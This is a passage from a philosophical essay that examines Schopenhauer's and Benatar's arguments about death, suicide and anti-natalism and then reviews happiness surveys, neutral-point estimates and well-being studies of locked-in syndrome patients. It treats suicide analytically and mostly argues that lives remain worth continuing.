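
Later in the chapter he adds that death can appear good to people who are suffering. Epicurus's argument can't support this claim, because it rules out benefits to the dead as well as harms.

### What death leaves untouched

Schopenhauer thought that the intellect is a function of the brain, so consciousness and memory end at death, but he denied that the will ends too. When a pendulum comes to rest, nobody supposes that gravity has ceased to exist. He says we have no more reason to think that the force which moved a living body becomes nothing when the body dies. He imagines an autumn leaf that complains about its destruction and refuses to be consoled by the thought of next spring's leaves. He says the leaf should recognise itself in the force that drives the whole tree.

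Schopenhauer accepts that the individual stops existing at death, but denies that the individual is what we most fundamentally are. He offers this as a consolation, though he admits it won't satisfy people who hope to survive as themselves. For a pessimist it is bad news, because the will goes on striving and suffering in every other living thing. Schopenhauer compares the will to a rainbow that stays in place however quickly the drops change. This is why he calls suicide vain and foolish.

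Schopenhauer's leaf is right that the new leaves "are quite different leaves", and it was objecting to its own end. But if the will's survival is not *my* survival, its later suffering is not mine either. Michael Fox made this objection in 1980, comparing Schopenhauer's doctrine to the modern view that everything consists of the same matter and energy, which seems irrelevant to someone who wants their own suffering to stop.

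Marshall tries to answer Fox with Parfit's idea that what matters in survival can continue even when the person doesn't. Schopenhauer accepted psychological connections between individuals, since he believed that in compassion one person literally feels another's pain, and he took some reports of telepathy seriously. He also thought that time belongs only to appearances. Marshall infers that such connections could extend beyond death. In his late writings Schopenhauer considered palingenesis, the idea that a dead person's will receives a new intellect in a new birth. Marshall is unsure how seriously Schopenhauer took this idea, and it can't have been his original reason for calling suicide futile, because he had already done so in 1818.

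Marshall admits that this metaphysics is hard to defend today. Even if it were true, Ruth's connection to anyone born after her death seems too weak to make that person's suffering matter to her as her own. In Parfit's case of the divided brain, the two survivors share the man's memories, character and plans. But according to Schopenhauer, nobody born after Ruth's death could remember any of her life or inherit her intellect.

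### Rejecting the conditions of life

Schopenhauer's main argument, in section 69 of the first volume, is that suicide expresses the will to live rather than rejecting it. In his view, a suicidal person in despair still wants life and its pleasures, and is "only dissatisfied with the conditions" of life. Someone who had really turned against the will to live would have lost interest in those pleasures.

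In *Schopenhauer on suicide and negation of the will*, Masny (2020) breaks the argument into four claims. "Salvation" here means the lasting peace of someone who has stopped willing.

1. Suicide does not lead to salvation.
2. Suicide prevents a person from attaining salvation.
3. People can attain salvation in another way.
4. Salvation is better than what death brings.

The second claim is partly trivial, since the dead can't attain anything. But Schopenhauer also thought that the suffering that drives someone to despair might have brought them peace if they had lived through it. He compared such a person to a patient who stops a painful operation before it can cure him.

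Marshall considers the objection to this comparison that the patient still has his disease and the dead do not. One defence is that the will survives death, but a better one is that the patient also loses the health he would have had. On this defence, dying is a mistake because it prevents something much better, which an Epicurean cannot accept. Schopenhauer's case against suicide therefore relies on the deprivation account, which is incompatible with what he took from Epicurus in chapter 41.

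Jacquette, in *Schopenhauer on the ethics of suicide*, raises a different problem. The argument doesn't seem to cover someone who isn't trying to escape from anything and who fully understands that the will is the essence of the world. Masny replies that, on Schopenhauer's view, this understanding quiets all willing, so the person would want neither to die nor to live. They would also know that salvation, which is better than death, was available to them. This reply answers Jacquette only if salvation really is better.

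### Compassion and renunciation

Schopenhauer calls the real release the denial of the will to live. He thinks space and time make a single will appear as many separate individuals, and most people are taken in by this appearance and put themselves first. Compassionate people partly see through it and stop drawing a sharp line between their own interests and everyone else's. Those who see through it completely feel the suffering of every living thing as their own and stop wanting anything for themselves. He thinks few people get this far by understanding alone. More often they are changed by great suffering of their own, but suffering doesn't always change people, and the change may not last. The sculptor Benvenuto Cellini changed in this way once in prison and again during an illness, but went back to his old self each time the trouble was over.

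Schopenhauer says that someone who has denied the will is full of inner joy and peace, even though a life of chastity and voluntary poverty looks joyless from the outside. He compares satisfying a wish to giving a beggar alms that keep him alive today but leave him hungry again tomorrow, and resignation to inheriting an estate. But this peace is never secure, because wanting keeps returning as long as the body lives, and even saints have to overcome it repeatedly.

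Schopenhauer allows one possible exception to his case against suicide, an ascetic who dies because he has stopped willing altogether, not because he intends to die. He says such a case may never have been fully established, and that most reports described the people involved as insane. Masny argues that such a death would not be suicide.

The denial of the will is puzzling. Janaway, in *Different kinds of willing in Schopenhauer*, asks how anyone can will not to will, and who would be left to enjoy the result if everything is will. He suggests that people who deny the will give up only egoistic willing, so they can still will other things and, in particular, act morally. This makes the doctrine easier to understand and much more attractive, because the saint still cares about things but no longer puts himself first.

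If suicide is futile because it leaves the will untouched everywhere else, sainthood seems futile too, since the saint's renunciation doesn't stop anyone else from willing. The difference has to lie in what happens to the person. David Hamlyn complained that Schopenhauer never makes clear what the saint gains that death would not also bring. Masny answers that the saint experiences peace and contentment, while the dead experience nothing.

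That is a good answer, but it requires Schopenhauer to admit that life can contain something worth having. Masny concedes that if the peace is good in its own right, a whole life that contains it may be good too, and it becomes harder to say that never existing would have been better. The peace also seems to be more than relief from pain, which would make it a counterexample to Schopenhauer's claim that all happiness is negative.

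His praise of compassion raises another problem. Sandra Shapshay points out that if suffering leads people to salvation, those who relieve it would seem to be doing harm. Masny replies on Schopenhauer's behalf that helping people makes no lasting difference to how much they suffer, and that compassion is valuable mainly for its effect on the compassionate person. This may make his system consistent, but it isn't believable. A doctor who cures a painful illness has usually made a lasting difference, and the reason to cure the illness is to help the patient.

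### A mistake and not a crime

Schopenhauer rejected the religious and legal condemnation of suicide. In his essay "On Suicide", from *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, he says that neither the Old nor the New Testament prohibits it, so the clergy have had to invent philosophical arguments, which he thinks are bad. He objects to their accusations of cowardice and madness, and to the English practice of denying people who killed themselves an honourable burial and seizing their property. He argues that we would feel indignant on hearing that an acquaintance had committed a murder or a theft, but would feel grief and sympathy on hearing that he had taken his own life.

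Schopenhauer thinks suicide is a mistake, but writes that "from a mistake to a crime is a far cry". He accepts only one moral reason against it, the one given in section 69, that suicide replaces a real release with an apparent one. He admits that this reason depends on an ascetic ideal that no European moral philosopher had adopted, and says that without that ideal there are no moral grounds for condemning suicide.

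Schopenhauer is right that people who die this way don't deserve blame or punishment, and their families certainly don't. But someone who doesn't deserve blame may still have had reason to live. He also overlooks a moral reason against suicide in his own ethics. Masny quotes his basic principle: "Harm no one; rather help everyone to the extent that you can." A suicide usually causes other people lasting grief and ends everything the person could have done for them. In his essay, he mentions this grief only as evidence that suicide isn't a crime, never as a harm.

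### Without the metaphysics

Schopenhauer's basis for calling suicide futile is that a universal will survives each person's death, so someone who doesn't believe in that will has no reason to accept his argument. Without it, his philosophy is still not a case for suicide. He needed an objection to suicide only because he held that non-existence is preferable, and his arguments for that view don't show that any particular person's life is not worth continuing.

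His observation about motives also survives. Marshall has to make it very strong to defend the charge of futility. On his reading, a suicidal person ultimately wants to go on living with no suffering at all, and death provides neither the life nor, given Schopenhauer's metaphysics, the freedom from suffering. Few people want anything so extreme, and Paolo Stellino describes cases in which the motives seem quite different. But many people in despair would want to live if their pain eased or their circumstances changed, and death can't give them that. Schopenhauer expected new circumstances to bring only new forms of suffering. Without that pessimism, his observation is more hopeful and gives us reason to address the conditions a suicidal person rejects, because illnesses respond to treatment and circumstances do change, often with other people's help.

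The idea that suffering can lead to insight is less useful. Some people say a terrible period changed them for the better, but Schopenhauer himself says suffering doesn't reliably do this. The chance of insight is no reason to leave anyone in pain that others could relieve. The peace he describes may not require a universal will, since someone can become less self-centred and less anxious whatever the world is ultimately made of. But few people achieve it, and most people's reasons for living are more ordinary.

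In the same essay, Schopenhauer describes suicide as an experiment to find out what death will change. He calls it clumsy because it destroys the consciousness that was waiting for the answer. This argument requires only the termination assumption, not a metaphysics of the will.

Cholbi (2021), in *Schopenhauer, suicide, and contemporary pessimism*, finds the futility argument unconvincing on several readings. He suggests Schopenhauer could instead say that suicide is usually mistaken because it fails to show integrity in the face of the truth about the human condition. This fits Schopenhauer's admiration for people who face suffering without illusions. But it gives a reason only to those who already accept his pessimism, and it could sound like a reproach to someone who needs help.

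Compassion is the best remaining reason against suicide. Schopenhauer explained compassion by saying that other people are really oneself, but nobody needs to believe this to care about a friend, and the explanation arguably makes compassion look more selfish than it is. A pessimist has especially good reason to value compassion, because the worse life is, the more people need one another's help. Someone in despair may feel sure that nobody would miss them, but other people are in a better position to judge that.

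Compassion gives people a reason to stay alive for others, but a pessimist who does not accept Schopenhauer's metaphysics might still ask whether they have any reason to stay alive for their own sake. David Benatar, who is such a pessimist, answers by distinguishing lives worth starting from lives worth continuing.

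## Benatar on lives not worth starting and lives worth continuing

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, agrees with Schopenhauer that never existing would be better than living, but his argument doesn't involve a universal will. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that having children is wrong, a view called anti-natalism. The University of Cape Town's page on the book also lists the thesis that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity became extinct as a result.

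Benatar denies that people who already exist would generally be better off dead. Some critics think his arguments commit him to that view, which they call pro-mortalism. Whether they are right depends on how he distinguishes starting a life from continuing one.

### The asymmetry argument

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar compares a world in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

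| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, unless it deprives somebody |

In the first row, never existing is better. In the second row, existing isn't better, because the absence of pleasure in (4) deprives nobody. Only never existing has an advantage, so Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

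Benatar uses "good" and "not bad" as comparative terms here. He agrees that the absence of pain in (3) is neutral in itself, but he calls it "good" because it is better than the pain in (1). He calls the absence of pleasure in (4) "not bad" because it is no worse than the pleasure in (2).

Most people would give Brown's imaginary life, with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain, a value of 4 and never existing a value of 0, and conclude that the life is better. Benatar rejects giving absent pleasure a value of zero, because that makes the 12 units an advantage over having none. On his view, the pain counts against existing but the pleasure doesn't count in its favour, so never existing would still be better even if the life had 12,000 units of pleasure.

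Benatar illustrates this with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but lacks the capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy. Skott Brill objected that quick recovery is good only as a means, while pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replies that the analogy only needs a good whose absence deprives nobody. But lacking the capacity doesn't deprive Healthy because he already has the health it would restore, whereas someone who never exists doesn't already have what pleasure would have given them.

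In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper accepts the asymmetry but denies that it warrants the conclusion. One way to resist the conclusion is to use an idea McMahan considered about early deaths, that happiness can compensate for suffering even when it gives nobody a reason to create or extend a life. X's 12 units of pleasure would then be no reason to create X, but they would make up for the 8 units of pain, so the pain would be no reason against creating X. Benatar insists that the absence of pain is always an advantage. He also suggests that avoiding harm might take priority when we create a life, even if we can balance harms against benefits within a life. That priority would give him his conclusion, but it goes beyond the four cells and needs its own defence.

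### The judgements offered in support

Benatar supports the asymmetry by saying that it best explains four common judgements:

1. We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
2. It is strange to have a child in order to benefit that child, but it isn't strange to avoid having a child because the child would suffer.
3. Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret, for a child's sake, that they didn't create a happy one.
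4. We are rightly sad about distant people who suffer, but we needn't be sad about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Not everyone accepts these judgements. David Spurrett pointed out that people do talk about having a child for the child's sake. Benatar answers that people also address the dead in death notices, and that this is strange even though people do it.

Other critics accept some of the judgements but explain them differently. Metz proposed that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar complains that this merely restates the first judgement. Rivka Weinberg pointed out that only people who exist at some time have interests, so creating a miserable child harms somebody's interests, but not creating a happy child doesn't harm anybody's.

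Benatar thinks Weinberg's explanation is selective because it considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties. When people keep them, the pattern is reversed. A couple who create a happy child have advanced somebody's interests, while a couple who avoid creating a miserable one have advanced nobody's. Benatar fairly asks why we should consider only the outcomes of breaking the duties, but his own explanation faces a similar question. The four cells describe the pattern in the judgements more than they explain it. They imply that absent pain counts even though nobody enjoys its absence, while absent pleasure doesn't count because nobody misses it.

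The third and fourth judgements may not support the asymmetry. Both compare sufferers who exist with happy people who don't. If we instead compare happy people who exist with sufferers who don't, our reactions reverse. We can be glad about happy people on a distant island, but hardly anyone is relieved that there are no people suffering on Mars, for the sake of those who would have suffered. Parents can be glad, for their daughter's sake, that they had her. These reactions seem to depend on whether the people exist, not on a difference between pleasure and pain.

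David Boonin combined two principles to explain the first judgement. One treats pleasure and pain symmetrically when we compare existing with never existing. The other says that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make a choice if there will be an actual person for whom that choice made things worse. This rules out creating a miserable child but not failing to create a happy one, since then there is no actual child for whom things are worse. Benatar accepts that this explains the first judgement but objects that a principle about wrongdoing can't explain the others, which aren't about duties. He also asks why we should avoid making things worse for actual people instead of choosing whatever makes things better for them. But many people already think that harming somebody is more serious than failing to benefit them. Benatar replies that this priority would itself lead to anti-natalism,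 given how much harm a human life contains. That follows only if the harm matters more than the good that comes with it, and people who are glad to be alive dispute this.

### Whether anyone benefits from never existing

The word "good" in cell (3) causes another difficulty. If it means good *for X*, there is nobody for the absence of pain to be good for, because X never exists. If it means good *in general*, then the absence of X's pleasure seems to be bad in general, and the asymmetry disappears.

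Benatar says we should compare the world where X exists with the world where X never exists by the interests X has in the first. This explains why the absence of pain (3) is better than its presence (1), because X has an interest in not being in pain. But X also has an interest in pleasure, so by the same standard the presence of pleasure (2) should be better than its absence (4). Benatar denies this because the absence of pleasure deprives nobody, yet he doesn't require the absence of pain to relieve anybody. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, accepts that all the premises can be true on one interpretation but argues that an ambiguity makes the argument invalid.

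Benatar defends the second row by imagining beings called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. It seems bizarre to think that the world is worse because it contains no shmersons. He concludes that pleasure is good for beings who exist, but that it isn't also good for there to be beings who have it. This is plausible, but we can say the same about pain. If shmersons would also get terrible earaches, we could say that earaches are bad for shmersons who exist, without saying that the world is better because it contains no shmersons. Creating a shmerson whose life was nothing but earache would still be wrong, because somebody would then have a terrible life.

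If Brown is right that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, both rows fail. We could still ask, as with Schopenhauer, whether a well-informed person would want X's life to take place, but the answer depends on X's pleasures as well as X's pains.

### An almost perfect life

Boonin imagined a Lucky Child who will experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. The asymmetry argument implies that coming into existence harms even this child. Benatar accepts this and says the child is lucky compared with other children but still "not lucky enough". Schopenhauer had to say much the same about the happy woman and the pinprick.

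Benatar thinks the verdict seems wrong to people because evolution and a bias towards optimism have shaped their intuitions. He believes people would accept the asymmetry if they didn't see its implications. But examining a principle's implications is an ordinary way to test it. Someone who is more confident that the Lucky Child is lucky than that all four cells of the asymmetry are correct has good reason to reject one of the cells.

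Benatar's view of completely painless lives creates a further problem. Brown quotes Benatar as saying that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. Suppose one possible child would live for a single pleasant minute without pain. On Benatar's view, never existing is as good as this minute and better than the Lucky Child's life. It seems to follow that the minute is better than the Lucky Child's life, which is absurd.

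Benatar could say that the longer life is better in a direct comparison, because someone exists in both cases and is deprived of pleasure in the shorter one. But then the Lucky Child's life is better than the minute-long life, the minute-long life is as good as never existing, and never existing is better than the Lucky Child's life. These comparisons form a circle, like those between Campbell's three medicines. Benatar might accept the circle, as McMahan did, but then it would be much less clear what we should prefer if it is "better never to have been".

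### Why a life can be worth continuing

Benatar's second argument against having children is about the quality of life. He argues that people are bad at judging how well their lives are going, and that their lives contain far more bad than they notice. Even if both claims are wrong, he argues, parents take a serious risk with somebody else's welfare. He says the asymmetry argument establishes that coming into existence is a harm, while the quality-of-life argument shows how great the harm is.

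Benatar thinks that a life that wasn't worth starting can still be worth continuing. People who never exist have no interest in existing, but people who do exist have interests in continuing to exist, and he says these are typically very strong once fully developed. They can outweigh defects that would have been good reasons not to create the person. For example, he thinks being born without a limb makes a life not worth starting, but it obviously doesn't make a life not worth continuing.

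Many people will disagree with Benatar's example of the missing limb, but they can still accept his distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. A couple might have sensible reasons not to adopt a sick and difficult dog. If they adopt it anyway, five years later they may have good reason to keep it, because by then they love it and it depends on them. They can still think their original reasons against adopting it were good.

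Christopher Belshaw objects that if something in a life is a reason not to start that life, it is also a reason to end it, provided the thing is still in the future. He adds that the asymmetry argument needs only a little pain to count against starting a life, and nearly everyone has some pain ahead of them. Benatar replies that Belshaw overlooks the interests people acquire by existing. He accepts that future pain may count against continuing a life, but to justify ending it, the pain has to outweigh everything the person would lose.

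Benatar's four-cell table also allows for the difference between starting a life and continuing one, because absent pleasure is bad if it deprives somebody. Benatar says that death deprives the person who was alive before it. The absence of pleasure after death is therefore bad, so we can't use the table's second column, which describes never existing, to conclude that being dead is better than living.

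Benatar thinks suicide is rationally defensible more often than most people believe, but he denies that his arguments make it preferable for most people most of the time. He thinks many people who have died by suicide, including many young people, had lives worth continuing, and he emphasises the suffering that suicide causes those left behind. In an interview published by Oxford University Press (2017), he says that life is bad "but that death is too".

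### Annihilation

Benatar's *The Human Predicament* (2017) adds another reason to think death is bad. Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, quotes Benatar's claim that people have "an interest in continued existence itself" as well as in the good things the future would bring. Death destroys the person, and Benatar thinks this is bad apart from any goods the person loses.

Benatar supports his view partly with Kamm's point that people mind everything being over. Kamm's Limbo Man would like to spend time in a coma before living the rest of his life, which would delay the end without giving him any more good experiences. Benatar also thinks his view explains why it is fitting to regret a death that prevents only suffering. Even if such a death is the lesser evil, somebody has still gone out of existence. His view also distinguishes an early death from a late birth, since being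 born late doesn't annihilate anyone.

Timmerman responds with the case of Diego, who is very ill. Diego can either die now or endure a period of pain and then exist for ever at a well-being of zero, with nothing good or bad ever happening to him. Suppose that annihilation has a value of −100 and the pain has a value of −99. Benatar's view implies that Diego should endure the pain to avoid annihilation, but Timmerman thinks this would be a mistake, because Diego would gain only bare existence. If delaying annihilation is also worth something, a millisecond of pain might be worth enduring for another week of existence. But a millisecond of pain every week for ever would add up to an infinite amount of pain.

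Benatar could say that annihilation matters only as a tie-breaker, so any amount of pain is worse. Timmerman replies that annihilation would then be less bad than a pinprick and could hardly explain why death is a serious evil. One could also respond that these imaginary futures leave out most of what people want from continued existence. People who want to go on living usually want to do so as themselves, with people they know and a chance that something will happen. But if those things are what matter, losing them is a deprivation, which the deprivation account already covers.

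For the question of continuing, it also matters whether a later annihilation is less bad than an earlier one. Suppose that a person's remaining years have a total value of *f*, and that annihilation would have a value of −*a* if it happened now and −*b* if it happened at the end of those years. Continuing is better when *f* − *b* is greater than −*a*, which means that

*f* + (*a* − *b*) > 0.

If annihilation is equally bad whenever it comes, *a* and *b* cancel out and only *f* matters, as on the ordinary deprivation account. If annihilation has a value of −100 now and −70 later, the delay is worth 30, so years with a total value of −20 would still be worth living.

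Benatar thinks annihilation is best delayed because nobody can get over it. Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, doubts that this is a reason to delay. She imagines Jill, who knows that her unhappy relationship will soon end and that she will never get over the break-up. Jill still has no reason to prolong it. But Jill will exist after the break-up and can be better off without the quarrels. Annihilation leaves nobody to be better off, so the comparison is weakest where Benatar thinks death differs from other losses.

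### Whether very bad lives can be worth continuing

In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (*Utilitas*), Leak (2026) argues that the quality-of-life argument, if it is right, weakens the case for continuing a life as well as the case for starting one. Unlike critics who appeal to Epicurus, Leak accepts for the sake of argument that death annihilates people and deprives them of good things.

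The first half of the article applies the deprivation account to Benatar's view of life. Leak argues that if even the best lives are very poor, most people's futures contain more bad than good, so death would spare them more than it would take away. Leak considers one exception, based on Benatar's concession that thinking well of one's life can make it somewhat better. A cheerful outlook that added 30 could raise a future worth −20 to 10. Leak thinks this could only happen to people in their prime who had escaped most of life's usual harms, and that even they would have little to lose.

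In the second half, Leak considers whether annihilation changes the result. Leak argues that losing one's memories, values and hopes is just another deprivation, and that people may mourn because of what they themselves have lost. In one of Kamm's variations on Limbo Man, the man can choose between the coma and a slightly larger amount of good. Leak thinks he should choose the larger amount, and concludes that delaying annihilation can't matter enough to outweigh a bad future. But even if a small benefit outweighs the delay in this case, it doesn't follow that a large amount of suffering always would.

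Leak concludes only that if Benatar's anti-natalism is true, ceasing to exist is better for most people, and doesn't discuss what anyone should do. Sullivan-Bissett defends a similar conclusion and also separates it from what morality or reason requires. She sets aside obligations to other people, which anyone making an actual decision would have to consider. A reader who is sure that most people's deaths are bad for them can use the same reasoning in reverse and conclude that Benatar is wrong about life.

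Even if human lives are "very poor", it also doesn't follow that they contain more bad than good. Benatar measures lives against perfection, which he compares to marking a student's work out of 100. A mark of 30 is poor but still above zero. If lives are poor only because people could in principle be much healthier, wiser and longer-lived, they may still contain more good than bad, and death would still be a loss. But then falling short of perfection doesn't show that starting those lives was a harm, just as a mark of 30 doesn't show that the student would have done better to submit nothing.

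If Benatar instead means that most lives contain more bad than good, the quality-of-life argument can support anti-natalism without the asymmetry. But then Leak's challenge is serious, because the deprivation account no longer explains why most deaths are bad, and continuing to live is better only if people's interest in existing is strong enough to outweigh the excess of bad over good. Benatar replies that the worse we take death to be, the more suffering a life worth continuing can contain. That is true, but he doesn't establish how bad annihilation is or how much people gain by delaying it.

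Benatar has a better reply for some lives. Starting a life may have been a serious harm because of terrible things that have already happened in it. Those things count against starting the life, but they are over, and the years ahead may be good. Terrible things that might happen later are uncertain, and people can often prevent or treat them. Sullivan-Bissett answers that hunger, tiredness and queues are present from the start. That is true, but few people would give up a year of life to avoid them.

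Benatar's claim about risk fits the distinction best. Having a child exposes someone to the risk of terrible suffering without their consent, and that person would have missed nothing by never existing. An adult who already has friends and plans may reasonably find the same risk worth taking. So someone could object to having children on these grounds and still think that most people's lives are well worth continuing. But this argument doesn't show that coming into existence is *always* a harm, and parents can reply that most people seem glad to have been born.

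### If death deprives nobody

Benatar's explanation of why the four cells don't apply to death assumes that death deprives people, which Epicureans deny. In 2012 Sullivan-Bissett and Rafe McGregor argued that if the Epicureans are right, the asymmetry leads to pro-mortalism, because after a death the absence of pain would be good and the absence of pleasure would not be bad, as in the second column of the table.

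Benatar replies that this conclusion follows from his view only when it is combined with Epicureanism, which very few people hold. He adds that if Epicurus were right, everyone would have to accept that killing people doesn't harm them. Sullivan-Bissett answers that Benatar's own conclusions are unpopular too, so he can't dismiss Epicureanism for being unpopular. That seems fair, but Benatar has a stronger reply in his later work, where he argues that Epicureans can't think death is good for anyone either.

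Sullivan-Bissett thinks an Epicurean can avoid this by accepting cell (3), where the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it. But an Epicurean has no reason to accept cell (3). If good and bad require somebody aware of them, the absence of pain can't be good for someone who has died or was never born. A consistent Epicurean should therefore reject the asymmetry argument instead of extending it to death.

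An Epicurean could be a pessimist and keep part of Benatar's distinction. They could believe that most lives contain more pain than pleasure, and that it is wrong to create people who will suffer. They wouldn't have to conclude that anyone should cease to exist, because being dead would benefit no one. But they couldn't say, as Benatar does, that continuing to live is better for someone than dying, since on their view the dead lose nothing. Their reasons for continuing to live would have to come from the people who need them and the things they enjoy or care about.

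## How well people can judge whether their lives are worth continuing

Benatar's second argument against having children depends on the claim that people's lives go much worse than they think. If he is right, we can't learn much about how good people's lives are by asking them. But people can also think their lives are worse than they are, especially when they are ill or depressed, and this is the more dangerous mistake when someone is wondering whether to go on living.

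### Living the last twenty years again

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a test in part 10 of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which three characters discuss whether a good God could have made so miserable a world. Demea suggests asking your acquaintances whether they would live the last ten or twenty years of their lives again. He expects them to refuse and to say that the next twenty will be better. Philo, the sceptic, adds that people are "terrified, not bribed" into continuing to live, because they are afraid of death.

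People can refuse Demea's offer to relive past years without thinking that those years were bad. Similarly, Schopenhauer's dead could decline to rise again without wishing that they had never lived. Someone might dread going through a parent's last illness a second time, even if the rest of the period was happy. And if reliving the past means giving up the future, the answer depends on which of the two looks better. A woman whose last twenty years were worth 5 each, and who expects the next twenty to be worth 6 each, will prefer the future, with a total of 120, to the past, with a total of 100, although both are good.

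Someone might refuse an offer to relive her last twenty years because she expects the next twenty to be better. Demea, in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, would say that she is too hopeful. Perhaps she is, but that wouldn't make the last twenty years bad. Accepting the offer wouldn't prove much either, since a man might relive a miserable decade to spend it with a friend who has since died.

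The third character, Cleanthes, says he feels little or none of this misery, and estimates that people have a hundred enjoyments for every vexation. Philo replies that an hour of pain can outweigh a month of ordinary enjoyment, and that nobody could add up all the pleasures and pains. Researchers have since tried to measure some of them.

### Ladders and moments

The most widely reported figures come from a Gallup poll. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at the top, 10, and the worst at the bottom, 0, and to say where they stand on it. According to Our World in Data, more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries typically take part each year. Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world's happiest country. UK and Canada slide* reports that Finland came first, with 7.764, in the 2026 World Happiness Report, which averages the answers from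 2023 to 2025. The geography site Mappr puts Afghanistan last at 1.446, far below the next lowest, Sierra Leone, at 3.251.

These averages hide large differences within each country. The ladder also doesn't have a rung marked "not worth living", so someone who chooses 4 may only mean that life could be a lot better.

General ratings also depend on memory. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, explain why they distrust people's answers about how much they usually enjoy something, such as looking after their children. People may work out how much they ought to enjoy it, or worry about what the interviewer will think. They also give too much weight to the best or worst moment and to the end, and ignore how long the experience lasted. Kahneman and Riis note that how people feel as they live doesn't always match how they evaluate their lives.

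Experience sampling avoids some of these problems by asking people how they feel at that moment. In *Emotions in Everyday Life*, Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015) used a smartphone app to question more than 11,000 people, most of them several times. On average, participants felt only positive emotions 41 per cent of the time, only negative ones 16 per cent, and both at once 33 per cent. They felt joy 35 per cent of the time and anxiety 29 per cent.

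So participants felt something positive about three quarters of the time and something negative about half of the time. How much of their time was unpleasant depends on how we classify the moments when they felt both. Krueger and his colleagues count a moment as unpleasant if its strongest emotion is negative. By that rule, between 16 and 49 per cent of the app users' time was unpleasant.

Cleanthes was wrong about the hundred enjoyments, but Philo's point about intensity still holds. If we set the mixed moments aside, the negative moments would outweigh the positive ones only if they were on average more than about 2.6 times as bad as the positive ones were good (41 ÷ 16). The app users were volunteers with ordinary lives, and most of their bad moments were probably nothing like the torments Philo had in mind, though a pessimist may still think they were bad enough. The method has a more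 serious gap, because people in agony don't usually answer questions on their phones.

### Where people put the zero

To tell whether a score of 4 is good or bad overall, we need to know which score is neutral. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collected the surveys they could find and converted the answers to a 0 to 10 scale.

| What researchers asked about | Respondents | Average answer |
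|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between a longer life and a healthier one | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
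| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, but it combines answers to very different questions. Most people seem to think that an unsatisfying life can still be well worth having, which would explain why the question about the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction gets much higher answers than the questions about death. Several of the samples are tiny, and some of the surveys are unpublished.

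The value of extending a life depends heavily on where the neutral point is set. Dupret and Plant consider someone who would live another thirty years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60, and if it is 2, they are worth (7 − 2) × 30 = 150. A neutral point of 5 would also imply that living longer would be bad for a great many people, while a neutral point of 0 would imply that even a life of constant agony couldn't be bad. Dupret and Plant suggest that the right neutral point depends on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist could put it at the middle of a scale of happiness, but if well-being is a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each person to decide where the neutral point is.

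Nobody can use these numbers to find out whether their own life is worth continuing. They are averages of other people's answers, mostly about imaginary situations. The calculation also depends on how good each coming year would be, and nobody can know that from a low score today.

### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

People often misjudge what it would be like to live with a condition they have never had. Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke, leaves people fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by moving their eyes. Healthy people may assume that such a life couldn't be worth living.

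Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. These 65 rated their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before they became ill. Forty-seven (72 per cent) gave a rating of 0 or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

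The survey doesn't establish that most people with locked-in syndrome are happy. The 47 happy respondents were 28 per cent of those invited, and the people who didn't reply may have been the worst off. Patients also needed a caregiver's help to answer, which may have discouraged complaints. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the reported happiness harder to interpret. Even if everyone who didn't reply was miserable, dozens of people reported good lives in a condition that many of us would expect to be unbearable. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that earlier researchers also found patients' quality of life to be better than their caregivers and relatives assumed.

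### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

Benatar would respond that if people who can hardly move say they are happy, perhaps people will say so whatever their lives are like. He thinks three tendencies inflate such reports. People remember good things more easily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They adapt to misfortune, so their satisfaction recovers even when their circumstances don't. And they judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, so they overlook the bad things that happen to everyone.

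All three tendencies are real, but adaptation may change how good a life is as well as how the person judges it. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes several changes that can follow an illness. In recalibration, people start to use the scale differently. A man who has learned what severe pain is like may call his headaches mild, although they hurt as much as before. In reprioritisation, different things become important to people. If the man used to care most about football and now cares most about talking to his daughter, his life contains more of what he cares about than it would if he still longed to play.

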